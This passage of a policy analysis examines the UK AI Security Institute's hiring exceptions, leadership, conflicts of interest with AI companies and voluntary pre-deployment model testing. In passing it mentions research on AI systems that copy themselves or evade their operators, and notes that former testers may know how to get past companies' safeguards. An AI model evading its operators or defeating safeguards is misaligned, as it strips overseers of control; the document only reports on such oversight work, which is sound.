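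Short terms weaken accountability. If AISI misses a danger in a model and the mistake comes to light three years later, the people who designed the test may have left, and MPs would have to question successors who know it only from the files. Temporary staff may also hesitate to bring bad news to the managers who decide whether to seek an extension for them, though someone who already plans to leave may speak more freely than a career official would.

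AISI seems to want more continuity in its leadership. Its advert for a director gave an expected stay of at least three years, though this doesn't bind either side.

### Has AISI lowered its standards?

Owen, by then the Commission's permanent chief executive, said that the regulator had helped AISI by applying its principles flexibly, "not by lowering standards". She is probably right about competence, since repeated technical tests and interviews are a demanding way to choose an engineer, and an ordinary competition need not include any test.

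But the legal standard of merit also requires appointing the best person available, and interviews can show only that a candidate is good enough. An open competition that ranks all applicants protects stronger candidates whom nobody at AISI knows. AISI relaxed that protection, though its public adverts preserved some of it. The Commission's account of the pilot presents its own work as a success and includes a grateful quotation from AISI's chief technology adviser, but it gives no figures for how long hiring took, how many people applied or how many appointments broke the conditions.

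The Commission had been more critical of exceptions in its 2024 review. It began the review after a political row over senior civil service jobs given to several officials with links to the Labour Party soon after the July 2024 election. *Appointments row* (Brecknell, 2024) reported accusations of "cronyism". Gisela Stuart (2024), the head of the Commission, wrote to departments that August and cited the importance of public trust in such appointments.

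The Civil Service Commission examined the exceptions that departments had made on their own authority in July and August. It counted 550, about half as many as it expected based on the previous year, and was "largely satisfied" with how departments had handled them. It found only two breaches of the rules, both over record-keeping at the Foreign Office. But some departments had made appointments for the full two years without explaining why they couldn't hold a competition sooner, and some business cases were thin or relied on budget pressures, which are not a valid reason for an exception. The Commission did not reconsider any individual appointment. Its audit committee separately reviewed how the Commission had approved the senior cases and was content with the process.

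None of this was aimed at AISI, whose better-paid recruits fell outside the main review. The more obvious danger there is unintentional favouritism, rather than party patronage. A few companies and universities have trained a large share of the experts in AISI's small field, so its managers will often know the applicants and could favour those who share their outlook. An open ranking makes such favouritism harder.

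The criticism about the two-year maximum applies to AISI. All 15 of its appointments on the 2025 list were for 24 months. When the first of them appeared, in April 2025, the institute was 17 months old and the taskforce that preceded it had been announced two years earlier. Urgency had been a convincing argument in early 2024, but it was much weaker by then. By April 2026 AISI was recruiting research scientists through open competition on similar pay, so it can evidently hire that way.

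AISI's best argument for hiring without open competition would be that open competitions bring in weaker people or lose the best ones to faster employers. That may be true, and the Commission could check, because departments must give it any recruitment information it reasonably requires. It could compare the two routes on time to hire, number of applicants and how many recruits were still there after two years. Until someone publishes such a comparison, open competition should be AISI's normal route, with exceptions for jobs where it can show that waiting would do harm.

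The Commission is better equipped than most other bodies to hold AISI to account, because it can demand records, publish breaches and withdraw a department's freedom to make exceptions. But it oversees only how people are recruited. It leaves background checks to the department and has no role in judging whether AISI's recruits are good at testing models.

The Civil Service Commission admitted in 2024 that it would need more resources to give complete assurance across 70 departments and other bodies. In its full audits for 2024–25, it examined six exceptions from each organisation, a sample that could easily include none of AISI's lower-paid recruits. According to the Commission's *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (2026), 52 per cent of organisations had fully carried out the 2024 review's recommendations by March 2026, and the rest had partly carried them out.

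The Commission's audit rated DSIT "fair", the middle of the three grades the Commission actually gave. The Cabinet Office, which sponsors the Commission and took over AISI in July 2026, was one of six organisations that received the lowest of those grades, "needs improvement".

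## Who leads the institute: investors, advisers and intelligence officials

AISI appears to have advertised only one of its top jobs, the directorship, and not until June 2026, two and a half years after it opened. The government has said little about how it chose the institute's other leaders, most of whom came from technology investing, Downing Street, OpenAI or GCHQ.

| Leader | Post at AISI | Term | Background |
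|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | From June 2023, when AISI was still a taskforce | Technology investor |
| Oliver Ilott | Director | 2023 to August 2025 | Prime Minister's private office |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, then vice-chair | From 2023 | Governance lead at OpenAI |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | September 2025 to August 2026 | Chief AI officer at GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | Director | From August 2026 | Political adviser, startup founder, Rishi Sunak's AI adviser |
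| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer | From August 2026 | Career civil servant |

All of them except Beaumont worked on the institute or its predecessor in 2023. They can remember why AISI does things as it does, which is useful in a body whose researchers often come for two years. But the people who designed AISI have also gone on to run it, supervise it and advise the Prime Minister about it, so ministers hear about it largely from people with a stake in its reputation.

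### How they got their jobs

The government named Hogarth as chair eight weeks after it announced the taskforce. It doesn't appear to have advertised the post, and a full competition would have been hard to complete in that time.

Ilott was already a civil servant, so the department could move him into the job without an open competition. According to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*, he worked on Brexit, led the strategy team in the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce and then ran the domestic affairs team in the private office, the civil servants who manage the Prime Minister's papers and meetings. In August 2025 the department promoted him to interim director general for AI, a role that included responsibility for AISI and made him his successor's boss.

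That successor, Beaumont, started in September 2025. AISI confirmed his appointment only when a journalist asked the following month, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. An interim appointment lets a department fill a gap quickly, but this one lasted 11 months, and AISI took about nine months to advertise for a permanent director. Beaumont then returned to GCHQ, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported. GCHQ had probably lent him to AISI, in which case he would not have had to compete for the post.

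De Zoete has the most political background of the six. He advised Michael Gove, a Conservative education secretary, from 2010 to 2013, and later ran the digital side of Vote Leave, the campaign for Brexit. He founded businesses that helped people save on household bills, sat on the Cabinet Office's board and spent a year as Sunak's AI adviser. In March 2026 he returned to government as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. For *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, Trendall (2026) asked the science and technology department whether it had advertised that post or considered anyone else. The department replied only that it had followed the rules.

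The AI Security Institute advertised the directorship and promised a fair and open competition, in which shortlisted candidates would face a "fireside chat", a take-home task, a session with staff and a panel interview. De Zoete most likely won that competition, since the institute announced him as director about two months after the advert appeared. The government doesn't seem to have published how many people applied or who sat on the panel.

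He was a strong candidate. Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* credits him with leading the government's work on the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and on setting up AISI. But he already worked for the department that was hiring, and Ilott, the senior official recruiting for the post, had also helped to set up AISI. This is not evidence of favouritism, but a department in this situation should publish a few details about the appointment so that nobody has to wonder whether there was any.

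Sovereign AI, another government AI unit, did so that same month. Its *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) explains the new managing partner's recruitment in one short passage, which states that she was chosen from more than 60 candidates in a five-stage process lasting three months, and that ministers took no part.

Burnikell had been at AISI from the start, although UKTN also presented him as a newcomer. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, lists him as head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and most recently as deputy director of AISI's research unit, where he led the technical research and testing teams. His appointment was in effect an internal promotion, which the Civil Service Commission doesn't oversee.

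### What each background is good for

Hogarth's investing career gave the taskforce credibility with researchers and AI companies when it had almost no staff of its own. It also left him with shareholdings that the department had to manage as possible conflicts of interest.

Ilott knew how to get a decision out of Downing Street, which is valuable to a small unit. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists "backing from No. 10" among its resources, alongside funding and computing power. The risk is that AISI drifts too close to the government's own plans for AI. As interim director general, Ilott was responsible for both AISI and "AI opportunities", so an AISI finding that slowed the use of AI would have made his other responsibility harder. He has since moved further towards promoting AI. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August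 that he would run the Prime Minister's new taskforce, which leads efforts to get public services to adopt AI. The taskforce is part of the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, as AISI now is, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

An episode in November 2026 shows the value of AISI's access to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), published on 30 November, addressed the growing risks from AI. Burnham had seemed to regard AI as a side issue when he took office in July. The commentator Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get him "truly exercised". If Ough is right, a team of 200 civil servants helped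 to change the Prime Minister's mind.

But Burnham himself asked AISI to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He was launching a campaign for an international agreement on AI safety at the time, and the letter supported his case. AISI would presumably have found it much harder to publish a letter arguing that his plan wouldn't work.

Beaumont came to the institute knowing the intelligence agencies and the people in them. According to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, he had led an AI research lab, managed crises during major terrorist incidents and advised on security policy in London and Washington. An outsider would find it harder to learn what GCHQ already knows about an attacker's methods, or whom to ring there when a model turns out to be dangerous. Security clearance alone would be a poor reason to choose an intelligence official,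 because anyone who passes the vetting can get it. The 2026 advert for a permanent director required only "security check" clearance, which is not the highest level.

Leaders with an intelligence background are likely to make AISI less open. They have spent their careers in organisations that keep almost everything secret, but researchers outside government can judge AISI's tests only if it publishes them. AISI did not announce its new director for a month, which was a minor example, though it may have been an oversight.

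De Zoete knows ministers, investors and the AI companies, and he negotiated for Britain at the AI summit in Seoul. His past raises a question about political neutrality, but simple patronage probably doesn't explain his appointment, because he made his name with Conservatives and got both of his 2026 jobs under Labour governments. Trendall reported that when he returned in March, the Labour MP Josh Simons, until recently a minister, called him "exactly what we need more of".

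His job from March to August is a better reason for concern. The department had hired him to attract investment to Britain, which means pleasing technology companies, and testing their models properly will sometimes annoy them.

None of these people, except perhaps Beaumont, is an AI researcher by background, and AISI doesn't require its director to be one. It advertised the job as open to candidates who could show that they would learn quickly. The director handles policy, national security and operations, while the chief research officer directs the science as the director's equal. This should protect the scientific work from a director who wants a convenient answer, provided that the chief research officer is willing to argue.

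Having several senior leaders makes it harder to see who answers for a mistake. If AISI wrongly cleared a model's safeguards, MPs could reasonably call the chair, the director or the chief research officer. AISI added to the confusion by presenting its letter to Burnham as the work of its "Directors", de Zoete and Burnikell, when Burnikell's title is chief strategy officer.

### Jade Leung's two jobs

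Leung left OpenAI in 2023 to become AISI's chief technology officer. On 15 August 2025 the then Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, also made her his AI adviser. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that she replaced Matt Clifford, who had left for personal reasons. The government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), did not mention a competition. Leung would divide her time between Downing Street and AISI and report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. For the next 13 months, she both helped to oversee the government's evidence on dangerous AI and advised the Prime Minister on AI policy in general.

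There is a good practical case for combining the two jobs. Test results are technical and go out of date within months. An adviser who works with the testers can tell the Prime Minister what a result means and how confident they are in it, before several layers of officials have simplified it. She can also go back to AISI with the questions the Prime Minister needs answered. Few people in Britain could do either job well, so it is tempting to give both to one person.

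The case against this arrangement is that a prime minister also needs someone who can question AISI's work. Suppose its researchers report that a new model is safe enough, and the Prime Minister wants to know whether to believe them. The AI adviser is the natural person to ask, because she can read the report, spot any weak tests and press the researchers about them. Leung could do all of that, but not as an outsider, because the work was partly her own. In Bovens's terms, the Prime Minister was the forum but got expert help from the actor.

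Her brief as adviser made the problem worse, because it included helping Britain to "unlock the benefits" of AI and supporting economic growth. When she left, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised her for building up AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. An adviser pursuing both security and growth might, without being dishonest, give less weight to a worrying result that threatened an investment.

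Transformer pointed out that AISI was no longer her only focus, just as it was changing directors. The Cabinet Office later described both jobs as "full-time roles", so it is hard to see how one person could do both.

No public evidence shows that Leung softened a finding or steered a test to suit government policy. But outsiders would struggle to notice if she had, which is a good reason to separate the jobs even when the person holding them is honest and able.

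The benefits of having an AISI leader work in Downing Street are also easy to overstate. AISI's letter reached Burnham and seems to have influenced him in November 2026, two months after Leung stopped advising him. During the two months she advised him, AI looked peripheral to his plans. One prime minister's first few months are limited evidence, but they suggest that AISI can be heard in Downing Street without one of its leaders working there.

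Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Her roles still partly overlap, since she helps to lead AISI while advising a taskforce that promotes AI.

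Nobody appears to have taken over as the Prime Minister's adviser. The Cabinet Office promised an appointment "in due course". Burnham was still looking for someone on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a report in The Guardian. The new adviser would cover AI's effect on jobs, its use in public services and frontier models. Burnham could end the conflict in the role by choosing someone who doesn't also work for AISI.

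### From "safety" to "security"

Ministers changed AISI's mission seven months before an intelligence official took charge of it. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, days after Britain and the United States refused to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit. *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), published by the defence industry's trade body, ADS, reproduces the government's announcement. In it, the government set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The government also promised that the institute would work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

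Kyle said AISI's work wouldn't change, but the same announcement ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech", and the founding paper had listed bias as something to test for. The work could stay the same without a focus on bias only if AISI had done very little on it in its first 15 months. Even then, ministers were dropping a commitment they had made to Parliament.

Hogarth went further than Kyle and claimed that AISI's focus "from the start has been on security". Security was the largest part of the original plan, but Hogarth overstated its share. The taskforce's first advisory board, in September 2023, included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, as BusinessCloud reported. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the taskforce's earliest subjects. The founding paper, however, gave the institute a wider job than security. A month after the change of name, the AI Security Institute's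 *AISI Team* page still described its mission as understanding "the safety of advanced AI systems".

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies how data and AI affect society, objected at once. Say's article *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle. He accepted that national security was an essential duty and welcomed action on crime. But he complained that AISI might now deal "exclusively" with a much narrower set of risks, although biased AI systems were already causing discrimination and others would have to find out about it. He also said it was unclear whether the government had any plan to deal with those harms outside AISI.

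Birtwhistle's last point is the hardest to answer because Britain's regulators for unlawful discrimination and misuse of personal data have nothing like AISI's access to unreleased models. They will usually find a biased model only after it has started to affect people, which weakens the reply ministers could give, that Britain already has regulators for these harms.

His fear of an exclusive focus on national security has not come true. AISI's research areas in June 2026 included how AI might influence people's views and how society could cope as AI spreads. It has studied how chatbots persuade people and published the results in *Science*. Work on bias is the clearest loss, as bias doesn't appear among AISI's examples of its research areas.

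The AI Now Institute, an American research group, raised a different objection, which applies even if security is the right priority. Its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* warns that superficial checks in the name of security could make unsafe systems appear safe, and argues that testing must be kept separate from industry partnerships. On the day of the renaming, Kyle also announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests.

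### Did GCHQ's man change the work?

Observers writing within weeks of Beaumont's arrival expected him to push AISI further towards security. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw the appointment as a step towards defence and away from safety, in line with changes at similar institutes abroad. Transformer predicted that it would cement the existing focus and strengthen ties with the agencies.

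AISI's published work gives little sign that he turned it away from safety. Near the end of his time there, its research areas still included alignment, ways of controlling AI systems that don't behave as intended, and the possibility that AI could copy itself or evade its operators. An intelligence agency that wanted help only with hackers and weapons would not obviously choose these subjects. By June 2026 AISI had also awarded more than £27 million to over 60 outside teams through its Alignment Project. In October, after he had left, its home page prominently featured a study of how well freely downloadable models can carry out cyberattacks, but also its persuasion research, and the institute still listed alignment and control among its aims.

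The list of research areas on AISI's website doesn't show how many people work on each one, and AISI doesn't publish everything it does for the security agencies. Beaumont could have moved a third of the staff onto secret work without the list changing. There is no sign that he did, but Parliament would have to ask AISI for staffing figures to find out.

AISI's connection with GCHQ began with Keast-Butler's seat on the advisory board in 2023 and grew when ministers changed the institute's remit in early 2025, so it doesn't depend on de Zoete's predecessor. AISI's advert for the predecessor's replacement then listed leading its "engagement with the national security community" as one of the director's main duties, so de Zoete inherited that work although he came from politics and business.

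## Ties to AI companies and conflicts of interest

Some of AISI's leaders used to work for companies whose models it tests, and its chair had invested in one of them. Ties like these could lead a public body to serve the industry it examines, a problem scholars call regulatory capture.

George Stigler, the economist who formalised the theory of regulatory capture, argued that an industry normally acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes him and describes capture as industries coming to dominate the agencies or legislatures that oversee them. AISI doesn't regulate anyone, so a looser definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in the same paper, suits it better: "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". That definition alone is too loose, because a company affects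 AISI whenever it hands over a model. *Brainrot* (2026) adds the missing condition that the public body advances the industry's interests rather than the public's. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this can happen without bribery.

AISI can reassure others about a company's model, though it can't grant the company a licence or keep its rivals out of the market. It could run a lenient test, word a finding vaguely, publish late or avoid an awkward subject. The company could then tell ministers and customers that the British government had examined its model.

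Thomas Metcalf (2025), cited in *Law Proofing the Future*, identified three things that make an industry prone to regulatory capture: rapid innovation, companies that know more than officials do, and a concentration of resources in a few firms. AI has all three. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. That is some reassurance about a licensing authority, but much less about an AI security institute, which would favour a company mainly by speaking well of it.

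Company interests could reach AISI in four ways:

- *Shares.* Someone at AISI owns part of a company and would lose money if its model did badly.
- *Careers.* A tester examines the work of former colleagues, or hopes to join the company later.
- *Funding and contracts.* AISI or its ministers want something from the company, or AISI hires a firm that also works for it.
- *Shared outlook.* Nobody stands to gain, but AISI's staff see the risks of AI much as the companies do and test accordingly.

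### Shares

Hogarth was an early backer of Anthropic. His case is the best documented because DSIT published the terms he agreed with its permanent secretary in June 2023. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four of his investments that fell within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in all of them except Stability AI, and arranged to make no personal gain from that holding. He also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, although DSIT thought it was out of scope.

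The agreement fixed the sale price at the shares' value when he became chair, regardless of when they were sold. He therefore couldn't profit from any later rise in their value, including any rise caused by his own work. If the shares had risen by the time of a sale, however, the buyer paid less than they were worth. DSIT names no buyers and gives no sale dates.

Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023. It listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is 275 times as much, and the company's value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Each early share gained less, because Anthropic issued many new shares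 to raise money. If the new shares halved an early investor's percentage of the company, a stake worth £10,000 in June 2023 would still have been worth nearly £1.4 million at the listing price. DSIT hasn't published the size of Hogarth's stake, so his actual loss is unknown. He told The New York Times, in the report carried by The Indian Express, that selling was "expensive" but right, and that it "wasn't a trivial decision" for someone with a mortgage.

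Hogarth showed that even an investor with a lot to lose can divest, but he kept other business interests. He remained a general partner at the investment firm Plural, and by 2025 he spent only 10 days a year on AISI, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). DSIT required him to stay out of Plural's decisions about companies within AISI's scope, to step aside from government purchases involving companies he held interests in, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside interests. The terms appear to allow him a small passive stake, through a fund, in companies within AISI's scope.

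The arrangement depends on DSIT's view of which investments relate to AISI's work. DSIT judged that Hogarth's remaining investments and those his wife had made were unrelated, but it didn't name most of the companies, so outsiders can't check. Its published terms cover his appointment only up to 9 December 2025. He was still chair in May 2026, and the government doesn't seem to have published a reappointment or new terms.

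Much less is public about everyone else. The Civil Service Code forbids AISI's staff to use their position for private gain, but neither AISI nor its parent department appears to have published specific rules on share ownership for technical staff or the advisory board. AI companies commonly pay people partly in shares, so some recruits probably arrived with shares in companies that AISI tests. It is unclear whether they sold those shares or stepped aside from the relevant tests. AISI could publish a count of registered conflicts without naming anyone, as the National Audit Office did for the Vaccine Taskforce.

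Anthropic's listing makes this more urgent because AISI's unpublished results could now move the company's share price. Staff who hold shares can't always sell them quickly, since most of Anthropic's existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days before they can sell all their shares. Someone who left Anthropic for AISI this winter might have to keep some shares until May 2027 and stay away from tests of its models until then.

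### Careers before AISI

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) presented its leaders' industry experience as a strength. It named Leung, who came from OpenAI, along with its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield. Between them, Irving and Summerfield had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI says its technical staff come from industry, academic and non-profit laboratories, but it doesn't say how many come from each.

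The usual defence of hiring from industry is that few other places teach people how to build and attack frontier models. This is broadly true, although the taskforce also recruited from universities. The capture literature supports a better defence. One of Metcalf's three conditions is that companies know more than the officials watching them. Former insiders narrow that gap because they know which assurances to doubt and where a company might have been careless. A ban on hiring them would remove one way for companies to influence AISI, but it would also make AISI easier to fool.

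A tester can still find it hard to criticize a former team's work harshly, or may be too harsh if they left on bad terms. AISI could keep new recruits away from their old employer's models for perhaps a year, though this would be difficult for a body with about 100 technical staff and only a few companies to test. AISI doesn't seem to have published such a rule. Company ties can also become political, and the American government removed a director of its own institute who had worked at Anthropic.

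### Careers after AISI

Many of AISI's staff turned down huge pay packages to join, which suggests that money isn't their main motive. But AI companies will still be hiring when they leave, and testers who want to stay employable might judge those companies' models less harshly, even without a job offer.

Britain regulates such moves through the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, which the government last updated in October 2025. The rules cover people on fixed-term contracts, including AISI's two-year recruits. They apply for two years after a senior civil servant leaves and normally for one year after anyone else does. Leavers below the top grades need permission for a new job only in certain circumstances, such as if they have dealt officially with the new employer in the past two years or have seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Almost any AISI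 tester who joined a leading AI company would meet at least one of those conditions.

The department can approve the move outright or attach conditions for up to two years, including a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. Only cases from director general upwards go to the Civil Service Commission, which has advised the Prime Minister on them since the previous watchdog closed in October 2025. Departments still handle "the vast majority" of applications themselves, as Stuart wrote in *Advising on exits*. The Cabinet Office would decide whether AISI's director could join OpenAI.

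DSIT, AISI's parent department until July 2026, published decisions on six departures in 2025. Two of the six people went to Anthropic:

- A deputy director for international AI policy left in February and joined Anthropic's external affairs team in March. DSIT barred the official from contact with the government for three months and, for a year, from lobbying for policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular. The conditions allowed work on the partnership agreement that Anthropic and the government had just signed.
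- The head of AI engineering left on 1 December and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. The published conditions include no waiting period or lobbying ban.

A third official, the director responsible for AI opportunities and policy, became chief strategy officer of Nscale, which supplies computing power to AI companies. AISI does not appear in any of the six job titles, and DSIT issued no decisions between April and September 2024, when AISI was growing quickly. This is only weak evidence that AISI's people rarely go to companies, because departments publish decisions only about senior staff and their equivalents, so a research engineer could move from AISI to Google DeepMind without appearing on any public list. Nobody seems to have published a count of moves between AISI and companies in either direction. The only person whose departure from AISI is well documented planned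 to start a non-profit.

The conditions also deal with lobbying better than with what testers know. A tester who joins Anthropic might know how to get past OpenAI's safeguards, and a ban on lobbying ministers does not prevent them from using that knowledge. All six people had to promise not to use privileged information, but a breach would be hard to detect because no one can tell whether a good idea came from that information. A waiting period of a few months would work better, because this kind of knowledge goes out of date quickly. The rules allow a department to pay people while they wait, and AISI would probably have to do so to keep attracting testers.

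Enforcement is weak too. In July 2026, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, which oversees standards in public life, recommended that the Cabinet Office explore sanctions for people who break the Business Appointment Rules (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, 2026). The Civil Service Commission had already asked the public about sanctions and contractual obligations as part of its own review (Markson, *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules*, 2026). That review was due to finish by the autumn, but the Civil Service Commission doesn't appear to have published its recommendations.

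### The founders who went to Anthropic

The best-known moves involve two people who helped create AISI but didn't work in its test teams. One of them, Rishi Sunak, became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. The official advice on the appointment, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, found no suggestion that he had made any decision as Prime Minister in the expectation of getting the job. It described his dealings with the company as limited to one roundtable and perhaps some large events. The roundtable was the May 2023 Downing Street meeting that The New York Times credits as AISI's origin.

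Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic caused more trouble. He had helped to build the 2023 taskforce and had advised the Prime Minister on AI before Leung did. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science and pays for a commercial licence from Anthropic. The business department had reviewed the overlap and agreed that he would step back from any matters that raised a conflict, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

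The plan lasted five days. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told the AI minister in a letter that it created "a clear conflict of interest". In the letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford announced his resignation three days later, though he agreed to stay until November while ministers looked for a successor. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford presented the resignation as his own decision. Nobody has accused him of doing anything improper.

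On the day Matt Clifford resigned, a second committee, the Business and Trade Committee, asked the government to publish its conflict assessment and to say whether it would review the rules on moves between senior policy roles and technology companies (*Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). Neither committee seems to have published a reply.

MPs had no power to dismiss Clifford, but publicity was apparently enough to make him leave. It worked because he was well known and had announced his new job. MPs can't publicise an AISI researcher's move if they never hear about it.

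### Partnerships, grants and contractors

In 2025 the government signed memoranda of understanding with several AI companies, including Anthropic. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March 2026 that these provide "a framework for voluntary collaboration" on subjects such as innovation, safety and responsible development (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government wants the companies' expertise and infrastructure as well as their help with safety. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed a $45 billion computing deal with Nscale, a British firm, in August 2026. A minister who welcomes such deals has a reason to dislike an embarrassing test result. Rules about individual shareholdings and careers don't address any resulting pressure, because it would come from ministers.

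AI companies also help fund AISI's grants. When the government announced the Alignment Project in July 2025, it named Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers, along with public bodies and charitable funders. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in 2026. The money goes to outside researchers, not to the people who test the companies' models. It makes sense for companies to help fund research that should make their products safer, but AISI now examines companies whose donations it would like to keep. AISI should publish how much each company gives and whether any has a say in choosing projects.

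AISI's use of contractors is harder to follow. Its website describes "countless collaborations" with outside teams, but the page that sets out its resources doesn't list the firms it pays. A firm that tests a model for its maker and then for the government may not want to upset the bigger customer. But experience of testing companies' models is also a good reason to choose a firm, as it was with the taskforce's early partner ARC Evals.

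### A shared outlook

Companies can influence a public body without paying anyone if its staff come to share the companies' views. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about capture in AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting as one of the main ways companies exert influence, more than named direct advocacy. *Brainrot* makes a similar complaint, that company-led research shapes which AI risks policymakers take seriously. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence people send to regulators, cites a paper by Yew and Judge (2025) on how "AI safety" can become an argument against regulation. A company could, for example, tell ministers that AISI's voluntary tests make a law unnecessary.

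The claim that AISI has absorbed the industry's outlook is plausible but unproven, and it would be very hard to test. AISI's priorities resemble those of the companies' own safety teams: weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control. It does little on bias, which already harms people and could expose companies to lawsuits. But there are other explanations for these priorities. Ministers publicly took bias off the agenda during a political turn towards security. Researchers in AISI and the companies also trained in the same small field, and may agree because they are right. AISI has also studied how chatbots change people's political opinions, a subject companies would be unlikely to choose for it.

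AISI's strongest reply to all these worries is that it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A captured tester would be more likely to report no problems. Still, a company loses little when AISI finds a gap in private and helps to close it before release. AISI's Xander Davies told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". The findings are strong evidence against the crudest kind of capture, in which AISI ignores problems, but they can't rule out that it softens its wording or delays to suit a company.

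It is also unclear whether AISI treats all companies alike. Many of the known ties are to Anthropic: Hogarth's old stake, the jobs of Sunak, Clifford and two former DSIT officials, a partnership agreement and a share of the grant money. AISI could be tough on the industry as a whole and still slightly favour one company. To check, an outsider would need to compare how long AISI spent on each company's models, what it found and how soon it published.

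## Testing models only by agreement with their makers

AISI can examine an unreleased model only if the company that made it agrees. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to demand access, and that ministers would need new legislation to change that. In April 2026 this arrangement led to what is probably the most influential test AISI has published, but by September it had no access to at least one of the year's most powerful models.

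### One test from start to finish

AISI tests models under voluntary access agreements, which companies have no legal duty to sign. A company that has agreed once can refuse the next time without penalty, and outsiders will struggle to learn who has refused. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it can test, for commercial and security reasons, according to Parallel Parliament.

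Ministers have said more when the news was good. In June a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of a few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September the Cabinet Office volunteered that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If ministers can name those models, a yes or no about the others does not seem too sensitive to give.

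A company that agrees to testing decides how much to share. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A tester who knows how a safeguard works can go straight for weak points that an attacker with months to spare might find by trial and error.

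The company also decides how long AISI can test a model. When AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024, they had access for "a limited period", according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* from the US standards agency NIST. Some limits are sensible, because an unreleased frontier model is worth stealing and each extra person with access adds to the risk. The defence think tank RUSI recommends giving outside testers only the access and data they need, for a fixed time (*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). But under a voluntary agreement the company makes the final decision about what testers need, and a short testing period, such as a week, limits what AISI can find.

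AISI then tests the model's abilities and safeguards and sends the results privately to the company, which decides what to fix. Narayan, quoted by Computer Weekly, said the aim was to find and fix vulnerabilities before people use the model widely. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, write that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities this way. AISI doesn't seem to have published how many the companies fixed.

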